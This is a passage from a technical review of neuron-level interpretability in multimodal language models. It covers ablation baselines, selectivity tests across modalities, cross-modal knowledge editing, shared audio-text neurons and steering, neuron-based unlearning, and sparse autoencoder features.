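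Several random masks make a better baseline than one. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) both average over ten. Liu, Joshi and colleagues looked for components of text-only models that are more active the more a text resembles a story. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the 4,157 neurons they selected lowered accuracy on CosmosQA, a set of questions about personal blog posts, by 0.5 percentage points, while switching off random sets of the same size lowered it by 2.2 points on average. Random masks are evidently not always harmless, and a single one could give a misleading baseline.

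A stricter control would replace each selected neuron in the mask with an unselected neuron from the same layer that adds a vector of similar length to the residual stream. That length is $|h_n|\,\lVert v_n\rVert$, so a neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 0.2 matches one with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5. If the matched mask did just as much damage to tasks with pictures, the neurons' layers or the size of their contributions would be enough to explain the original result.

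Matching random neurons to the selected ones by layer can matter even when matching by activation size doesn't. In the study of cultures, Zhao and colleagues drew random neurons from all layers without fixing the number per layer. But the neurons they selected by entropy (LAPE) in LLaVA-v1.6 were concentrated in the earliest and latest layers, roughly where Lu and colleagues found the critical neurons of LLaVA-1.5. This only hints that those layers are more fragile, because the two models have different language models. Switching off random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected set, would show whether they are.

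Lin and colleagues matched the number of control neurons per layer in one experiment, but none of the studies discussed here appears to have matched activation size as well. That would be difficult for MINER's default mask, which already contains the highest-scoring neurons for every modality and so leaves few with large activations to use as controls. It would be easier for a mask of image neurons, which could be matched with equally active neurons that respond to text.

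### Removing outliers and sparing the first token

The most extreme neurons may have no match. If one neuron's activation reaches 1,000 and the next highest in the layer is 50, no other neuron comes close enough to match it. One can instead remove the 10 or 100 most extreme neurons from the mask and rerun the test. If a mask of 10,608 neurons halves a model's accuracy, but the same mask without its ten most extreme neurons barely lowers it, the damage depends on those ten. Switching off only those ten would show whether they are enough to cause it.

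This check should be standard for any mask based on Mean or Max, because it needs only two extra runs. Removing outliers could in principle discard a neuron that has huge activations but is specific to images, so researchers should test the removed neurons on every modality before dismissing them.

Replacing activations with their average works for neurons with a constant activation, but not for neurons that spike on the first token. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 1,000 on the first of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, its average is 10. Mean replacement therefore removes 99% of the spike and adds an activation of 10 to every other token. Using a separate average for the first position would preserve the spike.

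A simpler option is to leave the first token alone. Liu and colleagues switch neurons off at every position after the first, including those of the words the model generates. They explain that the first token is an attention sink with outlier activations, so if they changed it, the experiment would mainly measure damage to the sink. They also exclude it when they calculate the scores, so that its outlier activations don't affect which neurons are selected. GPT-2's input doesn't normally start with a special token, so they add an end-of-text marker at the beginning.

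If a mask does far less damage when it skips the first token, much of the original drop in performance came from disturbing that token. Any large drop that remains could still come from general damage, because outlier activations may also occur at other positions. In a multimodal prompt, it would be sensible to record the largest activations at the image and audio markers before deciding which tokens the mask should skip.

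### Checking what the model writes

A mask can lower accuracy by making the model's answers malformed while leaving its knowledge intact, as probably happened to Qwen2-Audio on MMLU. The simplest check is to read a sample of the outputs and count how many are empty, repetitive or impossible to score.

Liu and colleagues did this with a fixed rule. They call an output degenerate if it has at most two words or if its repetition rate is 0.6 or more:

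$$\text{repetition} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{number of four-word sequences}}$$

If a model writes "the cat sat down" five times in a row, the text has 17 four-word sequences but only four different ones, so the repetition rate is 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76.

They applied the rule after ablating features, patterns that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder learns to extract from the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, 12.7% of outputs were degenerate after this ablation, compared with 6.7% after ablating random features and 2.1% for the intact model. The ablation also made the outputs much less story-like. To check whether degenerate outputs caused this, the researchers excluded every prompt where the intact or the ablated model had produced one. The main effects changed by at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale, so they don't depend on the degenerate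 outputs.

For CosmosQA, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters.

In their study of cultures, Zhao and colleagues told the models to reply with the full text of one of four options. A program searched each reply for the options and took the last one mentioned. If it found none, it marked the answer wrong, so a formatting failure would have looked like lost cultural knowledge.

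They report that the masked models generally kept to the format, but give no figure. Their example is a picture of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still chose the correct option when a random set of neurons was masked, but chose a plausible wrong one when the neurons for Indian culture were masked.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the masks did not break the format. Masking the neurons selected for one culture with ConAct, a score that compares a neuron's top culture with the runner-up, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the other cultures by only 0.64 points on average. All the questions use the same template, so a mask that broke the format should have lowered accuracy on all of them.

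Counting changed answers can reveal a broad disturbance that accuracy alone would miss. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons that were active most often, Qwen2.5-VL changed about 17% of its answers, whichever culture the questions came from. Yet its accuracy rose by about one point, because slightly more answers became right than became wrong.

### Tests on tasks the mask shouldn't affect

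The most direct control is a task that shouldn't need the selected neurons. It should have the same answer format as the target task, and its score should have similar room to fall, so that the two tasks differ mainly in subject matter.

Liu and colleagues compared CosmosQA with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Both use four-option questions and were scored the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating story-related features lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on CosmosQA and 0.5 on OpenBookQA, while ablating random features lowered it by 3.4 and 3.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating story-related features lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 0.5 points, and ablating random ones by 0.4 and 0.2. Ablating the story-related features therefore did more harm on CosmosQA, where stories matter, than on OpenBookQA.

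The selected neurons showed no such pattern on these two tasks. They had passed a different test, in which switching them off made the models worse at predicting text, especially story-like text. A selective effect on predicting text doesn't guarantee one on answering questions.

For modalities, the control could be the same question with the picture replaced by words. The model might see a photograph of a red car in one version and read "A red car is parked in the street" in the other, then answer the same question about its colour. Testing the image mask and an equally large text mask on both versions gives a two-by-two table. With $D_{m,k}$ for the loss of accuracy on task $k$ under the mask for modality $m$, and $i$ and $t$ for image and text, selectivity is

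$$S = \frac{(D_{i,i}+D_{t,t})-(D_{i,t}+D_{t,i})}{2}$$

Here are three invented results, in percentage points lost:

| Result | Mask | Picture version | Text version | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Image neurons | 20 | 2 | 16.5 |
| | Text neurons | 3 | 18 | |
| General damage | Image neurons | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| | Text neurons | 21 | 20 | |
| Fragile picture task | Image neurons | 20 | 2 | 0 |
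| | Text neurons | 20 | 2 | |

All three image masks lower scores on pictures by 20 points, so a study that tested only pictures couldn't tell them apart. In the last case, the text mask produces exactly the same losses as the image mask, which suggests that the picture version is easier to disrupt. Without the text mask for comparison, the image mask would look selective.

Two things complicate the test for real models. Questions about pictures also contain text, so a text mask may badly harm both versions even if the image neurons are highly specific. In that case, $S$ understates their specificity, and the image row is more informative. The masks also have to be small enough for differences between their effects to show. Every mask in MINER reduced Qwen2-Audio's MMLU score to about zero, so comparing the masks there could reveal nothing. MINER's default mask merges all modalities, so it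 could fill only one row of the table in any case.

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with 25 cultures. They used half of the questions to select the top 1% of neurons for each culture and the other half to test the masks. All the questions were in English, so that the masks wouldn't simply pick out languages. These are some of the average losses in percentage points:

| Model | Score used to select neurons | Same culture | Other cultures |
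|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | ConAct | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | LAPE | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The first two rows are good evidence of selective damage. The last row clearly shows general damage, even though LAPE produced the largest same-culture loss of any score tested on LLaVA-v1.6. A researcher who looked only at the target culture would have ranked LAPE first for that model, ahead of the more selective ConAct. Frequency was misleading in the same way in the study of emotions.

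The averages are more reliable than the results for single groups. When Zhao and colleagues split India by language, switching off the neurons for the Marathi group raised accuracy on that group's 101 questions by 4.0 points, a net gain of only four correct answers. If a mask changes about 13% of the answers to 100 questions, as the ConAct masks did on average for the target culture in Qwen2.5-VL, the standard error of the change in accuracy can be as high as 3.6 points. With 1,000 questions it would be at most 1.1 points, small enough to detect a selective loss of 5 points with some confidence.

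## Testing whether modalities use separate or shared neurons

A mask can lower a model's accuracy on questions about pictures but not on questions about text, even if the model stores its facts only once. The masked neurons may only recognise who is in a photograph, while a shared set supplies the facts about that person. Two studies from 2026 tested sharing more directly and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Fu and colleagues argue that vision-language models keep facts in separate pathways for pictures and text, while Lin and colleagues argue that audio-language models recognise sounds through neurons that also represent the matching words.

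### Facts that change only when there is a picture

Fu and colleagues edited facts in three models and then asked about them in different ways. One edit makes the model call the plant *Abutilon theophrasti* by the wrong name, "Rydberg's penstemon", so a reply that gives this name has to come from the edit.

To explain why edits made with pictures often failed in text-only questions, one study compared the top-ranked neurons for text-only, image and combined queries. In InstructBLIP, the text-only and image lists overlapped by 0.018 among the top 50 neurons and by 0.022 among the top 1,000, while the image and combined lists overlapped by about 0.93. The text-only and image lists also overlapped very little in LLaVA, but they overlapped by about 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

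Even the lowest figures are well above chance. Two lists of 1,000 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 352,000 in InstructBLIP's language model would share about three. If 0.022 is the fraction of each list that overlaps, the real lists shared 22.

The combined query includes the picture and, like the text-only query, names the plant. In InstructBLIP, it selects almost the same neurons as the image query, which leaves the name out. Most of the difference between the image and text-only queries therefore comes from the presence of a picture, rather than from the missing name or the need to recognise the plant.

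That doesn't mean the fact comes from a separate store for pictures, because image tokens could change which neurons contribute most at the final position, whatever the image shows. A simple control would be to attach an irrelevant photograph, say of a parked car, to the text-only question. If the list moved just as far towards the image list, the selected neurons would reflect having any picture in the prompt rather than a second copy of the fact.

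### What editing both sets repairs

The researchers' remedy, DECODE, edits both sets of neurons. It takes the top 40 neurons for the text-only query and the top 40 for the image query (20 of each in InstructBLIP) and adds a learned vector $z_n$ to each neuron's output vector:

$$\tilde{v}_n = v_n + z_n$$

Training adjusts the text neurons using text-only questions and the image neurons using image questions. It makes the new answer more likely and penalises other changes to the model's predictions.

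This table compares DECODE with four other editing methods. Each cell gives the percentage of edited facts the model answered exactly right, first without a picture and then with one:

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 28.1 / 99.6 | 26.6 / 99.6 | 27.8 / 99.8 |
| IKE | 10.8 / 3.8 | 36.5 / 13.1 | 84.7 / 25.2 |
| FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 | 92.7 / 97.0 | 79.8 / 92.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 98.2 / 98.8 |
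| DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 91.1 | 92.7 / 97.6 |

SERAC has by far the largest gap, but it is not evidence about neurons, because SERAC stores the edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to check whether a question concerns one of them. The classifier most likely failed to match text-only questions to the stored edits. IKE, which puts the new facts into the prompt as examples, has the opposite gap in all three models.

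FiNE is the most relevant comparison because it also edits selected neurons. Its gap was 18 points in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and 4 in LLaVA. LLaVA had a smaller gap than Qwen-VL even though its two lists overlap much less, which is the opposite of what should happen if separate neurons caused the failure.

Ordinary fine-tuning has almost no gap, but it greatly changes the model's outputs on unrelated questions. Fu and colleagues measured how similar those outputs were before and after the edit, with 100 meaning no change. Fine-tuning scored between 1 and 32, and DECODE between 45 and 94. Both methods change the text-only answers, so DECODE's main advantage over fine-tuning is that it changes unrelated outputs less.

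DECODE edits one set of neurons and then the other, and the results after each stage are more informative about separation than the final scores:

| Model | Neurons edited | Text-only questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| | Image | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| | Image, then text | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA | Text | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| | Image | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| | Text, then image | 94.5 | 91.1 |

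In InstructBLIP, where the two lists barely overlap, editing only the image neurons changed 86.7% of the text-only answers. In LLaVA, editing the image neurons after the text neurons raised text-only accuracy from 65.9% to 94.5%. Neither should happen if the model answers text-only questions without using the image neurons. More likely, many of the edited neurons promote the new answer whenever they are active, and are active for both kinds of question.

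Editing only the text neurons in LLaVA changed just 25.8% of the answers to questions with a picture, which suggests some separation between the modalities. But the second stage adds both a new set of neurons and training on the other kind of question, so either could explain the repair. Training one fixed set of neurons on both kinds of question would distinguish the two explanations. The edit can also succeed at neurons that never held the old fact, because it adds a new vector.

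### The same attribute in sound and in text

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that represent the same attribute in a recording and in a written description. For each label $c$, such as "angry", they take the $k$ neurons with the highest distinctiveness scores in each modality and keep those that appear in both lists:

$$S(c) = \mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{audio}}(c) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{text}}(c)$$

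They measure overlap as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one (the Jaccard index). In this table, each cell gives the average overlap for matching labels, such as the sound of a dog and a description of a dog, and then for mismatched ones:

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 0.245 / 0.093 | 0.094 / 0.075 | 0.264 / 0.100 |
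| Emotion | 0.174 / 0.113 | 0.121 / 0.074 | 0.202 / 0.115 |
| Gender | 0.144 / 0.070 | 0.127 / 0.046 | 0.098 / 0.072 |
| Language | 0.177 / 0.089 | 0.125 / 0.087 | 0.216 / 0.090 |

For animal sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni, each list contains 200 neurons, so an overlap of 0.245 means they share about 79. Unrelated lists would have an overlap of about 0.0002. Matching labels overlapped more than mismatched ones in all 12 cases. The difference was statistically significant in all nine cases the researchers could test; gender has only two labels, too few for their test. Cosine similarity between whole activation vectors, a measure like the one behind the Semantic Hub hypothesis, barely distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones.

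The mismatched overlaps are also hundreds of times higher than chance, possibly because some neurons vary a lot from label to label in both modalities and so appear in many lists. Overlap from these neurons is not evidence of a shared concept. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the mismatched overlap is about two-thirds of the matching overlap, so only about a third of the matching overlap is specific to the label.

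### Steering recognition with text

If sound and text share these neurons, a change calculated from text alone should affect what the model reports hearing. To test this, Lin and colleagues chose a target label $c_t$, played a recording with a different label $c_r$, and shifted each shared neuron's activation:

$$\tilde{h}_n = h_n + \lambda\left(\mu_n^{\text{text}}(c_t) - \mu_n^{\text{text}}(c_r)\right)$$

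Here $\mu_n^{\text{text}}$ is the neuron's average activation on the descriptions of a label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shift.

Steering the shared neurons produced the target answer significantly more often than steering random sets of the same size for 42 of 72 labels (24 in each of three models). These were 18 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% of clips without steering and 45% with the best random set.

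A silent clip contains no emotion, so the model's answer must have come from the steering. The experiment shows that later processing can use a pattern derived from text as evidence about a sound, but not that the model normally produces such a pattern when given a recording of a happy voice.

### Switching the shared neurons off

Lin and colleagues deactivated neurons to test whether recognition depends on the shared ones. They counted a task as declining once its accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, every target task declined with fewer than 4,000 neurons off, while the other tasks declined only after at least 36,014 were off.

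The target task declined first in every case except two in DeSTA2.5-Audio, but the result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 is uncertain. There, the decline began only with 74,073 neurons off, or 14% of the total, and the target task declined first in just 39% of repeated samples of the test data. Unusable replies don't explain the other results, because the masked models produced none when the target task began to decline.

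Lin and colleagues also switched off an equal number of the neurons most specific to audio. This did about as much damage as switching off the shared neurons, although 37% to 74% of the shared neurons were less specific to audio than any neuron in that set. They conclude that recognition relies on the neurons where sound and text align, not just on the most audio-specific ones.

That is reasonable, but the audio set may overlap with the shared set. The researchers selected audio neurons by audio score alone and, as they describe the procedure, did not exclude shared neurons. If many neurons are in both sets, similar damage is less surprising. A stricter test would compare shared neurons with audio neurons that are absent from the text lists. Even then, equal damage would show that both groups matter but wouldn't rule out neurons specific to audio.

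Another concern is that the mask might interfere with reading the question or writing the answer. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Lin and colleagues repeated both interventions at the audio positions only:

| Intervention | At every position | At audio positions only |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons off when emotion recognition declines | 1,618 | 12,804 |
| Neurons off when the other tasks decline | 71,812 | 189,409 |
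| Steering's lead over random neurons | 100% (reference) | 54% to 82% |

The target task still declined well before the others, so the selective effect doesn't depend entirely on the question or the answer. But this decline required masking eight times as many neurons, or 2.4% of the total. Much of the damage from the smaller masks must therefore have come from changes outside the recording, either alone or combined with changes within it. This control covers only one task in one model.

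### How both results can hold

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. One treats partial overlap as evidence of separation, while the other treats a similar overlap as evidence of sharing. If Fu and colleagues measured the shared fraction of each list, Qwen-VL's overlap of about 0.3 would be a Jaccard index of 0.18, which is in the middle of the range that Lin and colleagues found for matching labels (0.09 to 0.26).

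The much lower overlap in InstructBLIP and LLaVA still needs an explanation, and the studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Fu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A fact about a particular subject | An attribute with two to nine labels |
| Text input | A question that names the subject | A sentence that states the attribute |
| Other input | A photograph with a question | A recording, scored before the question |
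| Position scored | The final token | The recording or the description |
| Score | Push towards the answer word | Activation above that for other labels |

The most important difference may be that the descriptions of emotions contain the answer, while the questions about facts do not. A model that reads "The speaker feels angry" only has to represent anger, but to answer a question about a footballer's club it has to retrieve the club. The same model could therefore use shared neurons to represent anger in sound and text, yet retrieve a player's club in different ways depending on the modality.

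The results may also depend on the model. The language models in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 were updated on audio and text together, while the one in DeSTA2.5-Audio was kept frozen, and the effects there were weaker. Joint training may encourage modalities to share neurons, but DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a different language model and receives transcripts, so comparing these three models can't show whether joint training explains the difference.

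Differences in the position scored can't fully explain the conflict either. When Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits for pictures and text, they found almost no overlap at the positions of the data and 38% at the last position, but Fu and colleagues found little overlap at the last position in two of their three models. Applying both scores to the same content in one model would show how much of the conflict comes from the method. For instance, a test could measure each neuron's push towards "angry" at the final token, once after an angry recording and once after a written description of an angry speaker.

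Short lists can also exaggerate separation. Suppose four neurons contribute 6, 6, 5 and 5 to an answer when there is a picture, and 5, 5, 6 and 6 when there is only text. The top-two lists share no neurons, but the cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0.98. The overlap of 0.93 between image and combined queries suggests that random variation isn't the main problem in InstructBLIP, but reporting the correlation between all the scores would show whether the text-only neurons became irrelevant or just dropped slightly in the ranking.

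### What unlearning adds

Unlearning means making a model forget selected data, such as facts about a private person. If pictures and text use separate neurons, removing only one set should leave the facts accessible through the other modality. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that after unlearning with multimodal examples, models could often still answer text-only questions about the data. They proposed MANU, which removes neurons from both the vision encoder and the language model.

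One of MANU's four scores compares a neuron's average absolute activation on inputs with a picture and on text-only inputs:

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\left|\bar{Z}_{\text{multi}}-\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}\right|}{\bar{Z}_{\text{multi}}+\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}}$$

Two others make the same kind of comparison using the frequency of activation and its square, and the fourth measures variance. MANU adds the four scores, divides the total for the data to forget by the total for the data to keep, and removes the neurons with the highest ratios.

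MANU's scores are an odd way to find shared knowledge. A neuron that holds a fact about a person and is equally active for her photograph and her name scores zero on three of the four measures, so only its variance could get it selected. MANU's success therefore can't show that the important neurons are modality-specific, because its scores favour such neurons.

The researchers tested MANU on invented people with portraits and biographies, using multiple-choice questions with and without pictures. These are LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracies when 10% of the profiles were to be forgotten:

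| Neurons removed | Profiles to forget | Profiles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

When MANU removed 2% of the neurons, scores fell by 10.8 points on the profiles the model was meant to forget and by 1.8 points on those it was meant to keep. At 10%, they fell by 14.3 and 12.5 points, so most of the selectivity was lost. MANU reduced accuracy both with and without pictures, but these results don't show whether the same neurons were responsible for both reductions.

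Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reran MANU and found much weaker forgetting in the same model. When the model had to forget 5% of the profiles, accuracy on them fell only from 56.8% to 56.0% with pictures and from 50.4% to 48.8% without. Their own method, MIP-Editor, finds paths of influential neurons through successive layers instead of scoring each neuron alone. It finds a text path in the language model and a visual path in the vision encoder, then sets the neurons on both to zero. It retrains only those neurons, pushing the model's internal vectors for the unwanted profiles in a random direction.

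In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on the profiles to forget depended strongly on whether they edited one path or both:

| Path edited | Questions with a picture | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| Text | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Visual | 32.0% | 49.6% |
| Both | 4.8% | 9.3% |

This comparison can't show that the language model stores visual and textual knowledge in separate neurons, although Li and colleagues take it as proof that consistent forgetting requires both paths. The visual path is in the vision encoder, which has nothing to process when a question has no picture, so editing it alone left text-only accuracy unchanged. Adding it to the text edit should also have left text-only accuracy at 41.6%, but accuracy fell to 9.3%. The extra loss must come from changes in the language model, perhaps because the two versions trained its neurons differently.

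The final scores also seem suspiciously low for a model that has only forgotten the answers. If the questions with pictures are multiple choice, as in the benchmark's classification task, a model that guessed would score 4.8% only if each question had about 20 options. The edited model may have learned to avoid the right answer or to reply in an unusable form. On the profiles it was meant to remember, accuracy with pictures rose from 37.7% to 58.2%, which reflects extra training on those profiles more than retained knowledge, while text-only accuracy fell from 47.2% to 36.8%.

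### What selective fine-tuning adds

Selective fine-tuning uses neuron scores to decide which weights to update. *MNAFT* does this for translating text in images. It measures activations in the vision and language modules, identifies language-specific and language-agnostic neurons, and trains only the task-relevant neurons in selected layers. It reports better translations than full fine-tuning, other methods that update few parameters, and systems that perform the task in separate steps.

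This suggests that neuron scores can be useful in practice, but "language-specific" here refers to differences between languages, not between pictures and text. Updating fewer weights may also help by itself, since it leaves more of the original model intact. Training an equally large random set of neurons for comparison would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison when they assigned neuron roles at random. Even if the chosen neurons did clearly better, that would show that they are good neurons to train for a task, not that pictures and text normally use different ones.

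### Whether a neuron is the right unit

All these methods rely on each neuron having a reasonably consistent role, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may depend on many neurons. The lists for two modalities could therefore share a neuron that has a different role in each, or share no neurons even though the neurons on each list together produce nearly the same vector.

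Examples from Fu and colleagues illustrate this concern. When InstructBLIP was asked which country the Angora rabbit comes from, its top text neuron promoted names of countries. The same neuron ranked top for the image query and the combined query, and it promoted "golf", "hole" and "course". This neuron probably does not store a fact about rabbits, but it still counts towards the high overlap between those two queries. Another example aimed to teach the model that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The selected text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it seems to handle the start of the word "warbler" rather than the bird.

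Wang and colleagues keep neurons as the unit of analysis but use fuzzy sets to assign them to concepts by degree, so a neuron can belong strongly to one concept and weakly to another. They report that adjusting activations based on these assignments improved answers to questions about pictures.

Another approach replaces neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each has one meaning. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* applies this to CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text and trains them to give matching pairs similar vectors. To measure how far a feature $d$ favours images, it averages a ratio over $M$ image-text pairs:

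$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

A feature with a value of 3 on every image and 1 on every caption scores 0.75. The paper reports that features from a sparse autoencoder were more coherent than CLIP's original output dimensions and more often specific to one modality. This result counts against the idea that modality-specific units are just an artefact of studying neurons that each mix several features.

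The causal evidence is weak, though. The same paper removed some of CLIP's original output dimensions (which are not FFN neurons) and measured a classifier's accuracy using the remaining ones. Removing the image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% for random ones. Removing the text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. As expected, removing the dominant dimensions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but by at most one percentage point.

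Features can also look separate because of how the autoencoder works. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors from four CLIP-type models. They matched features that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs, then compared their directions. One matched pair, for baseball, had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so its image and text directions were related but far from identical.

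A single autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs more accurately if it splits such a concept into two features. When the cosine between the concept's image and text directions is 0.58, the best single direction lies halfway between them and loses $(1-0.58)/2$, or 21%, of each vector's squared length, while two separate features lose none. Lee and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, an autoencoder with enough features will make this split when trained only to reconstruct its inputs. A feature that is active only for images may therefore represent a concept that also has its own text feature.

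Whether features appear shared also depends on the autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard autoencoders produced many features active only for images or only for text in CLIP and three similar models. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, found more shared features. For a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah", it may first remove what is typical of images or of text, then use the same "zebra" feature for both.

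These feature-level results come from models that encode images and text separately, so they may not hold for a language model that processes both with the same weights. *SAVERA* (2026) reports that Pach and colleagues altered the output of a multimodal language model by changing sparse features in a vision encoder. But a vision encoder receives only images, so this result can't show whether the language model uses the same features for images and text.
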